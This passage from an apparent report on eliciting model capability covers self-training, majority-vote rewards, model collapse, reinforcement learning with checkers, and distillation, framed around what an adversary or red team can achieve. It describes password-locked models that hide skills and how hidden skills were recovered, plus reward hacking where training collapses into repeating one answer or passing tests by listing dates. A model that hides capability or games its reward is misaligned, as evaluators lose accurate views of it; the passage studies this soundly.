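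Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement. In the example, this is 0.27 / 0.60, or about 0.44. With some ways of asking the model to check its work, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. The smallest models had almost no positive gap, even when they could solve some problems.

The gap also varies with the task. It was close to zero for trivia questions, where a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, most models could not select their own correct solutions, even though checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. The largest Qwen2 model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but selecting among its own solutions added 17.0 points. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but little checked Sudoku.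 If so, a model may also be poor at checking its work in a rare specialised field, even when checking is easy in principle.

Once a model has trained on its selected answers, it can write new ones and select again. In experiments with school mathematics problems, the accuracy gap between the selected answers and the full set fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every model size. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than before when given many attempts, possibly because they were rejecting answers that were right but unusual. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, without the developer's later training, so newer models may be able to improve more.

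Lee and Liang tried a much stricter selection on Qwen3 models that had already been through the developer's later training. The model wrote eight answers to each question and put each answer through three checks. It guessed the question from the answer alone and compared its guess with the real question, then checked the facts and logic, and finally judged whether the answer was correct. It repeated each check five times and rejected any answer that failed even once. The table gives the average improvement in percentage points on two new benchmarks per subject, after one round of training.

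| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives figures twice as large for the 4B model because it adds the two benchmarks together.)

With the extra checks, the 4B model improved by 8.4 points in mathematics, compared with 4.9 points when it judged only whether each answer was correct, again five times. However, if the model generated only a few answers per question, it could reject so many under the stricter checks that little was left to train on.

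Lee and Liang also let the untrained model do the same writing and checking during the test itself, using up to 168 calls per problem, eight to write answers and 160 to check them. With these calls, the untrained 4B model scored 68.0% on the 2026 AIME, while the trained one scored 69.3% with a single call. So the extra calls provided most of the benefit of training. Training moves the extra computation to before the test, which might be worthwhile for an adversary who needs thousands of answers. A red team that only wants to know what the model can do could skip the training and use the 168 calls.

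The approach used no human-written answers for training, but it did have some outside help. The 53,125 mathematics questions came from an existing collection, and Lee and Liang chose which version of each trained model to keep by testing the versions on problems with known answers. Writing and checking the training answers could take up to 168 calls per question, or about nine million in total.

### Rewarding the most common answer

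A model can even select among its answers without examining them, by choosing the most common one. If 40% of its attempts at a problem give the right answer and the rest are scattered over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right, and rewarding the attempts that agree with it will make the model more accurate. But if 45% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, the same procedure rewards that answer and makes the right one less likely.

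Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. With two sets of competition problems, the model did about as well on new tests as one trained with the true answers. At its peak, it scored roughly twice as high as it had before this training.

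On DAPO, a third and harder set, the model improved until about 400 to 600 updates and then got much worse, while training with the true answers kept producing gradual improvement. Performance also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training went on for more than two passes through the problems.

After the collapse, the model responded to almost every problem with an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer. This earned a perfect reward because 32 identical answers always agree with the majority. Agreement had been a good sign of correctness while the model was attempting the problems, but training rewarded only agreement, which is easier to reach by repeating a fixed answer than by doing the mathematics.

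Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent this. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse well past the point where it had occurred. They could identify those problems by how often the model's answers agreed, so nobody had to supply solutions. Another way was to take the majority votes from the original model once and keep them fixed, so that the model couldn't change its own targets during training. They could also stop training when performance peaked, and holding back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers was enough to find that peak. An adversary who can check 170 answers may therefore get much of the benefit of having thousands, at least in a subject where the majority is usually right already.

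### Does repeated training on synthetic data ruin a model?

The model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment deteriorated because training rewarded the wrong thing, but a model can also deteriorate without any rewards. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each generation of models learns from text that the previous generation wrote. They call the resulting decline "model collapse". Models first lose rare material and may later produce text with little resemblance to the original.

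Random sampling alone can make models lose phrases. Suppose a phrase appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens and the successor copies the frequencies exactly, it will never use the phrase. On average, the phrase's frequency doesn't change from one generation to the next, just as the average gradient was zero. But chance moves it up and down, and once it reaches zero, no later model trained this way can recover the phrase. In this simple case, after enough generations, the models produce only one sentence.

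Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, first on Wikipedia text and then on its own continuations of that text. Later generations of the model became worse at predicting real text and sometimes wrote things that the original model would never have written. When the researchers mixed in 10% of the original data at each generation, performance declined only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals.

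They also proved a version of this for a model that fits a straight line to noisy data. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times as much as one. With accumulation, the newest data in round i make up 1/i of the total, and the squared error they add shrinks like 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many rounds there are.

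The original stories in the language experiment were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they protected the later models because they stayed the same. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically: models collapse if they learn from unstable sources, but can avoid collapse even when all their data are synthetic.

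Models can still get worse when the original data is kept. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images of faces, quality declined slowly, and details such as glasses tended to disappear. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but also constructs artificial cases in which it fails quickly. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

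Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in the research. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped growing.

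Collapse is a small obstacle for an adversary fine-tuning a finished model. One or two rounds often give most of the benefit, and anyone with the original weights can return to them if a round goes badly. Losing rare material is a more realistic problem. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it a real danger of synthetic data, though they think the general alarm is exaggerated. Self-selection can make it worse by rejecting correct but unusual answers. A model might improve on routine tasks while losing the one uncommon technique that a difficult project requires, and its average score would hardly show the loss.

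## How much does an outside check on the answers add?

Majority votes and self-checks can reward a mistake that the model makes consistently. An outside check, such as an answer key or a set of tests, doesn't share the model's mistakes, so it can keep correcting the model after votes and self-checks stop helping.

Take again the program that gives the date of Easter in any year. A programmer looks up the date for 20 years and turns each one into a unit test, which runs the program for that year and compares the result with the real date. Training then goes round a loop:

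1. The model writes many programs.
2. A computer runs the tests on each one.
3. Programs that pass every test go into the training set.
4. Fine-tuning on that set makes similar programs more likely.
5. The updated model makes new attempts.

Someone has to write the tests, but not a correct program. A real training run uses thousands of tasks because the aim is a model that can solve new ones.

### Versions of the loop

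Rejection sampling goes through the steps once. The original model makes all the attempts, a filter discards the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods for improving a model after pre-training.

Expert iteration repeats the process, with the newly trained model making the next set of attempts. Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to written reasoning in 2022 with STaR, which trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked it for reasoning that led to it.

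Reinforcement learning updates the model after every batch, so each attempt comes from a nearly current model. It also usually makes failed attempts less likely, instead of just discarding them. A popular method called GRPO has the model make a group of attempts at each task and compares each score with the group's average:

weight = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

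If 4 of 16 Easter programs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing program gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 1.6 million attempts to update a model 200 times, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per update.

Developers have combined these methods. Meta used only rejection sampling for the early chat versions of Llama 2 and later added reinforcement learning, according to *Llama 2* (2023). In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), Davis and Recht show that the methods are all the same procedure and differ only in how much weight they give each attempt.

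### What the pass rate determines

The pass rate, a, is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt. It determines which way training pushes the model, how much the accepted answers differ from what the model already writes, and how much each accepted answer costs.

Let p(v) be the probability that the model writes program v. Then a is the sum of p(v) over all the programs that pass the tests. Among accepted programs, v turns up with probability p(v)/a. The average effect of training on them is therefore

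Σ (p(v)/a) × ∇log p(v) = Σ ∇p(v)/a = ∇a/a = ∇log a

where the sums include only programs that pass. When a model trains on all its outputs, these effects cancel out. With a checker, the total probability of the accepted programs can grow, and training follows the gradient of its logarithm. As before, this holds exactly only for the first update on a set of samples.

The logarithm gives more weight to hard tasks. Raising one task's pass rate from 1/1,024 to 1/512 counts as much as raising another's from 1/4 to 1/2, since both double it. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the pass rate itself, so it gives the second improvement 256 times as much weight. GRPO is somewhere in between. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, but *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better results from a method that approximates it. It reports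 that models trained this way use repeated attempts at test time up to 20 times more efficiently than models trained with GRPO.

The second result concerns the difference between accepted programs and raw attempts. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes accepted samples as the model's own distribution restricted to answers that pass. Write q(v) = p(v)/a for this restricted distribution. Every accepted program is 1/a times as likely under q as under p, so the average difference in bits, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

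Σ q(v) × log₂(q(v)/p(v)) = log₂(1/a)

Suppose Alice sends Bob a program, and both have a copy of the model. The information that the check adds is the number of bits Alice can leave out of her message if Bob already knows that the program passes. This number is usually small. An expert's program, by contrast, might contain hundreds of bits that the model wouldn't have predicted, some of them useful knowledge and some only the expert's style.

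The cost takes one more line. Let c be the price of making and checking one attempt, and E the expected cost of getting one accepted program. The adversary pays c for the first attempt, and with probability 1 − a has to start again:

E = c + (1 − a) × E, so E = c/a

| | a = 1/4 | a = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between accepted programs and raw attempts | 2 bits | 10 bits |
| Average number of attempts per accepted program | 4 | 1,024 |
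| Average cost per accepted program | 4c | 1,024c |
| Chance that a group of 16 attempts contains no success | 1% | 98% |

Each additional bit doubles the cost. Twenty bits take about a million attempts, and 40 bits about a trillion.

So the loop stalls as a approaches zero. Well before the cost becomes prohibitive, most groups of attempts contain no success. In GRPO, every score in such a group is zero and so equals the average, which gives every attempt a weight of zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this an "optimization dead zone". Tasks that the model always solves are equally useless to GRPO, because every score again equals the average. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no sophisticated version of the method will help.

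When a model doesn't know a fact, its guesses usually have a very low pass rate. Suppose a factory closes on 10 of its 250 possible working days, and a model has to guess which ones. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible calendars, so a checker that only accepts or rejects a whole calendar is practically useless. But if the checker marks each day separately, the model needs at most 250 of those marks to work out the calendar. The checker has then supplied the calendar's contents, which should be counted in the data budget.

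### A hidden skill that rewards did not reach

Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless given the password, show how much the starting point matters. In one set, the researchers tried to recover the hidden skills without good demonstrations, using only a check on whether each answer was correct.

Their version of expert iteration ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the locked model made one attempt at each of 640 problems, for a total of 32,000 attempts over all the rounds, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. Both this loop and training on pairs of better and worse answers recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining mistakes in code.

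The results on mathematics were weak. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics, so it rarely found a correct solution to learn from. The selection rule probably made this worse, because at a pass rate of 1%, only about 6 of the 640 answers would be right, and wrong answers chosen at random would fill the other 58 places in the training set. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens instead, the loop had no useful answers to train on.

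The model already had the mathematical skill, since both the password and a few good demonstrations brought it out. So a red team that runs this loop without success hasn't shown that the model lacks the capability. Fine-tuning first on a few answers of intermediate quality made the loop work much better. An adversary might gain as much from a handful of mediocre demonstrations as from many thousands of attempts.

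These 2024 experiments may have had an unusually favourable starting point. The researchers had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, which left some trace of good answers for the loop to find. They warn that a naturally hidden skill might leave no such trace.

### Does the loop add capability?

Since the model writes every accepted answer itself, the loop may only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training. They measure pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model's pass rate on a problem is a, its chance of solving that problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − a)^k.

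A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse on pass@256. Suppose a model passes each of two tasks in 5% of attempts. It scores 5% on pass@1 and almost 100% on pass@256. After training, it passes the first task in 90% of attempts and never passes the second, so it scores 45% on pass@1 but only 50% on pass@256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts before training than after it. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

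Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions easier to sample but added no fundamentally new reasoning. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise found that the questions models were seen to solve only before training outnumbered those they were seen to solve only after it.

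A later experiment shows that reinforcement learning may need to change only a few of a model's token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The training had raised pass@1 on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the original model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%.

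The other substitutions were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting the word by a fixed rule cut the original model's score to 4.5%. The training seems to have taught the model when to stop and check, which is more than a change of style. In a solution averaging 6,200 tokens, 4% is still about 250 substitutions, each of which affects everything after it. With 256 attempts, the original and trained models both scored about 61%, in line with Yue and colleagues' results.

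#### Gains that the average hides

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass rate is probably around 1/8, and it will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's solutions less varied. Most updates in ordinary training are on problems like this.

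They followed the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times in a row. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Much of this loss came late. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

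When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on both benchmarks they tested. Their method can learn from these problems because it gives each failure a score of −1 instead of comparing it with a group average. This makes the failed attempts less likely and leaves more probability for everything else. A failed attempt still provides much less information than a correct answer, because there are usually many more wrong programs than right ones.

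A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails 256 times. If its pass rate is 1/1,024, it has a 78% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of solution strategies has the same problem. They found that 12.7% of a trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model. In one programming task, the original compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search, a much faster method, in 11. But a strategy that the original uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts, and the original was trained on so much code that its training data certainly included binary search.

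Neither side's pattern holds in all of their other results. At 1,024 attempts, coverage usually fell after training, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can raise coverage at a fixed number of attempts without adding any strategy, by making a very rare one more common.

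#### From no successes to all of them

The best evidence for teaching comes from a programming language that did not exist when the model was trained. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented the language for puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players sort robots by patterns on coloured tape. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

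Training with only a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as the pass rate predicts. The researchers therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of its tests that it passed. This soon stopped helping, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test, but it had produced a few complete successes. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. Success stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. At 768 attempts per update, those 450 updates took about 350,000 attempts. A red team that stopped after 400 updates would have reported that the model could not learn the task.

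Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover strategies the model could not carry out before. The model may still have relied heavily on existing knowledge. The puzzles in this family require a machine that recognises a given sequence of colours, a standard exercise in computer science, so part of what the model learned was probably how to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language. The trained models also did well on harder and recombined versions of problems they had trained on, but poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach. In a separate experiment with images, *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model's success rate on mazes with two turns rose from zero in 512 attempts to about 10%.

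*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. Suppose a program takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It writes the whole program correctly once in 1,024 attempts. If practice makes it 87% reliable at each step, it succeeds about once in four. With 30 steps, the same practice raises its success rate from about one in a billion to one in 64. The model already knew every step, but before the practice, no realistic number of attempts would have shown that it could write the 30-step program.

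For long tasks, then, elicitation is hard to distinguish from teaching, and an assessment may not need to distinguish them. It matters more whether the adversary can check answers when using the model. An adversary with tests for the real task can run the original model 1,024 times and keep the program that works. Training helps far more if the adversary has tests only for practice tasks, because the first answer then has to be right.

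### Easier tasks and new tasks

An adversary whose model almost never passes can start it on easier tasks. A model that can't write the Easter program might first practise finding leap years, then the day of the week for any date, then the date of a full moon. If this raises the pass rate on the Easter task from 1/1,024 to 1/4, each accepted program takes an average of 4 attempts instead of 1,024 and costs 1/256 as much.

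Cai and colleagues automated the choice of tasks. They gave the model 256 attempts at each mathematics problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed for its first success. They then trained it on a range of problems that were hard but not hopeless, and sorted again. Over three rounds, average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But each round also included a teacher model's worked answers to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, so the improvement did not come from the order of the tasks alone.

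Training a model on the parts of a task separately may not teach it to do the whole task. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills usually failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had first seen worked examples of problems with two chained parts learned, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems with three to five. Without those examples, it made no progress, even though it could solve each part alone. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, and recommends checkable tasks with several steps over isolated drills.

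A computer can cheaply join existing problems into new ones. The answer to one problem becomes a number in the next, so the checker for the second problem tests both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of joined problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with four billion weights scored 69.4% on these chains, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on the original problems. This method gives an adversary more training material without another expert, but only in subjects where they already have problems and answers.

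The model can also write the tasks itself. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method from Zhao and colleagues, a model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. It gets a larger reward for writing tasks that it seldom solves, but none for tasks that it never or always solves, which keeps the pass rate in the useful range. The method needs no tasks or answers written by people, because running the program gives a reliable answer.

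That reliability is hard to reproduce outside programming. R-Zero, a later method, has one copy of a model write mathematics questions and another answer them, but it treats the most common answer as correct. It therefore has no outside check and shares the weakness of any majority vote. An adversary's model might also write many practice tasks in subjects it knows well but few useful ones in the specialised field where it needs practice.

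### When the checker accepts wrong answers

A program could pass the 20 Easter tests by listing the 20 dates, and training would make programs like it more common. The pass rate a includes wrong answers that the checker accepts, so following the gradient of log a can teach the model to produce more of them.

Small error rates matter most on hard tasks. Let t be the probability that an attempt is really correct, and f the probability that the checker accepts a wrong one. If it accepts every correct answer, then

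share of accepted answers that are correct = t / (t + (1 − t) × f)

If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad programs and a quarter of the attempts are correct, 97% of the programs it accepts are correct. If only one attempt in 1,024 is correct, that figure falls to 9%, and the model trains mostly on programs that don't work. A checker that is good enough for routine exercises may therefore be useless for identifying the rare successes that an adversary most wants to find.

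Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the correctness check for code with a quality score from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model learned slightly faster at first, but its code eventually got worse because the highest-scoring programs were not always correct.

Answer keys have a different weakness, because they usually check only the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reward therefore doesn't depend on the reasoning. A wrong argument that happens to reach the right number earns the full reward. This may do little harm in a competition where only the number counts, but it could matter a great deal if someone later has to carry out the steps.

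Checkers can also reject correct answers, which makes training look more effective than it is. Mathematics benchmarks often accept an answer only if the model puts it in a box in the expected place. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the original model's scores rose on every benchmark. They attribute part of the apparent benefit of short training runs to models learning to put their answers in the expected format.

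The measured pass rate goes up whether a model is learning the task or the checker's mistakes. To tell which, somebody has to test the finished model with a check that wasn't used in training. For the Easter program, this means looking up the date of Easter for a few more years.

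## What does data from a stronger model add?

If the target model never writes a working program to calculate the date of Easter, a checker has no correct program to accept. A stronger model, called the teacher, may be able to write one, and the target model, called the student, can then learn from it.

A teacher model can supply both finished programs and the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, which show what else it was likely to write. How much of the information in these probabilities reaches the student depends on the form of distillation and on the trainer's access to the teacher.

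### Three forms of distillation

When the next word in a program starts a loop, for example, the student might give "for" a probability of 0.4 and "while" 0.6, whereas the teacher might give them 0.7 and 0.3.

In the form of distillation that Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, both models read the same text, and at each token training moves the student's probabilities for the entire vocabulary towards the teacher's. In this example, it raises the student's internal score for "for" by an amount proportional to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The trainer needs the teacher's weights or an interface that reveals all those probabilities, and both models must divide text into the same tokens so that their probabilities can be matched.

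The student can instead imitate the teacher's written answers. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a model in place of the expert. The teacher answers a set of questions, the trainer usually throws out answers with wrong results, and the student trains on the rest. It now sees one token drawn from the teacher's list, rather than the list. When the teacher writes "for", training raises the student's score for "for" in proportion to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and when the teacher writes "while", training lowers that score in proportion to 0.4. The average change is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.3, the same as with full probabilities. (When a model trains on its own draws, the same sum comes to zero.)

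It takes many draws to get close to that average, though. In 100 programs that reach this point, the share with "for" would typically differ from 70% by about 5 percentage points. The advantage of this form is that the trainer needs only text. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) write in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that this form dominates in work on reasoning because companies often keep their models' probabilities private and models from different families often divide text differently.

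In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores:

1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
3. The trainer turns each pair of probabilities into a score.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student makes new attempts.

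The score is

score = log₂(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student wrote "for", the token scores log₂(0.7/0.4), or about +0.8 bits. If it wrote "while", the token scores log₂(0.3/0.6) = −1 bit. The teacher only has to read the attempt, which takes much less computing than writing one. But the trainer needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which a plain chat interface doesn't provide. Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for the student's few most likely tokens, or for the whole vocabulary, at each step.

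| Form | Who writes the training text | What the trainer needs from the teacher | What the student gets at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | Anyone | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, with matching tokens | The teacher's whole list |
| Written answers | The teacher | Text | One token drawn from the list |
| On-policy | The student | Probabilities for the student's tokens | One score, or more if the trainer compares more tokens |

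*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why it helps to score the student's own attempts. A student that imitates finished answers practises only in situations the teacher got into. If it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a situation its training didn't cover, and its errors can accumulate. In on-policy distillation, the student gets feedback on the mistakes it usually makes.

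The feedback can also show where an attempt went wrong. In one example, a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. A larger model, acting as the teacher, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the earlier text. A pass-or-fail check would have provided at most 1 bit of information for the whole attempt, whereas the amount of feedback from the teacher grows with the attempt's length.

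### Teacher data compared with reinforcement learning

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it tested whether a smaller model would learn more from R1 or from its own practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other was trained to imitate 800,000 examples that R1 had generated, with no reinforcement learning.

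| Test (% correct, one attempt) | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

R1 itself scored 79.8% on the AIME, so the student came fairly close to its teacher. Smaller models seemed to need a teacher even more. In early trials of reinforcement learning with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME, while a distilled 7-billion-weight model reached 55.5%. (Reinforcement learning did later bring another 7-billion-weight model, one specialised in mathematics, to 22.3%.)

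These scores are no longer remarkable. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* describes a model with only 3 billion weights that scores 94.3% on the 2026 AIME after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-distillation. The comparison between the two methods is still useful, but it leaves out the cost of making R1, a model with 671 billion weights that went through its own large-scale reinforcement learning. An adversary who can use an existing teacher doesn't have to pay that cost.

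DeepSeek's experiment also doesn't show why the teacher helped. R1 is about 20 times as large as the student and presumably holds more knowledge. It may also have learned better methods that the student was already capable of using. One can separate these explanations by using a teacher that is the same size as the student and started from the same weights.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared training a mathematics model of 1.5 billion weights on its own correct answers with training it on a stronger model's. They first had the model write 256 answers to each of 7,500 practice problems and fine-tuned it on up to eight correct ones per problem. Its score on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. They then fine-tuned the original model on correct answers from a copy that had been trained with reinforcement learning, and it scored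 74.2%, almost the same as the copy's 74.8%.

The answers were correct in both cases, so correctness can't explain the difference. Length doesn't explain it either, and neither do words such as "wait" that suggest checking, because the copy used fewer of them. Kim and colleagues could not say what made the copy's answers better. Other groups got much more from a model's own answers by changing how it sampled or by selecting more strictly, so this result shouldn't be taken as the limit of self-generated data. It does show that a teacher doesn't need to be larger than its student or trained on text the student hasn't seen. Reinforcement learning had already found a better way for the copy to work, and the copy's answers reflected it.

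Learning a skill from a model that already has it takes much less computing than discovering it through reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result as a teacher for the original model. With on-policy distillation, the original model reached the teacher's level in under 10 updates. Distillation also worked with fewer and shorter attempts per update, so it took 50 to 100 times less computing overall.

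The same company ran on-policy distillation with a single problem, a calculus exercise about a limit. The student attempted it 5,120 times, the teacher scored every token, and the student's AIME score ended up roughly equal to the teacher's. An assessment that counted only problems would put the data budget at one and leave out the 5,120 attempts.

On-policy distillation also did better in larger runs. Qwen3's developers started with a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after imitating a teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines tried something similar with a student that had reached 60% by imitating a model's answers to 400,000 problems. The company estimated that the student would need about two million problems to reach 70% by imitation. With on-policy distillation,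 it got there with about 77,000. This cut the computing by a factor of 9 if the teacher's answers are already published, or about 30 if the trainer has to generate them.

Several developers now use the method to train their main models. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as examples. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers.

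### Does it matter who writes the text?

Training on fresh attempts from the student takes a lot of compute, because the student has to keep generating text throughout training. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that fresh attempts are often unnecessary.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that earlier comparisons changed several things at once. Methods that use the student's text also tend to measure the difference between the two models in another way. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, and reverse KL averages over the student's:

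forward KL = Σ p_teacher(v) × log₂(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

reverse KL = Σ p_student(v) × log₂(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

If a teacher uses two methods equally often and the student uses only one of them, reverse KL is 1 bit. Forward KL is infinite, because the student gives no probability to a method the teacher uses half the time. Training with forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does, while training with reverse KL lets it settle on one method.

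Piskorz and colleagues tested each measure with text from the student and text from the teacher. They used Llama students with 1 billion weights and teachers with 8 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The choice of measure mattered more. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 73% across configurations with forward KL, and from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. The student's own text helped on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but the advantage didn't reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

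In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the student generate all its attempts before training instead of producing new ones along the way. The teacher scored the attempts once, and the student trained on that fixed set. This method beat ordinary on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs and trained up to 11.4 times faster.

The table gives average scores for three pairs on four recent mathematics competitions. The figures in brackets are the share of the gap to the teacher's score that training closed, calculated as (score after − score before) / (teacher's score − score before).

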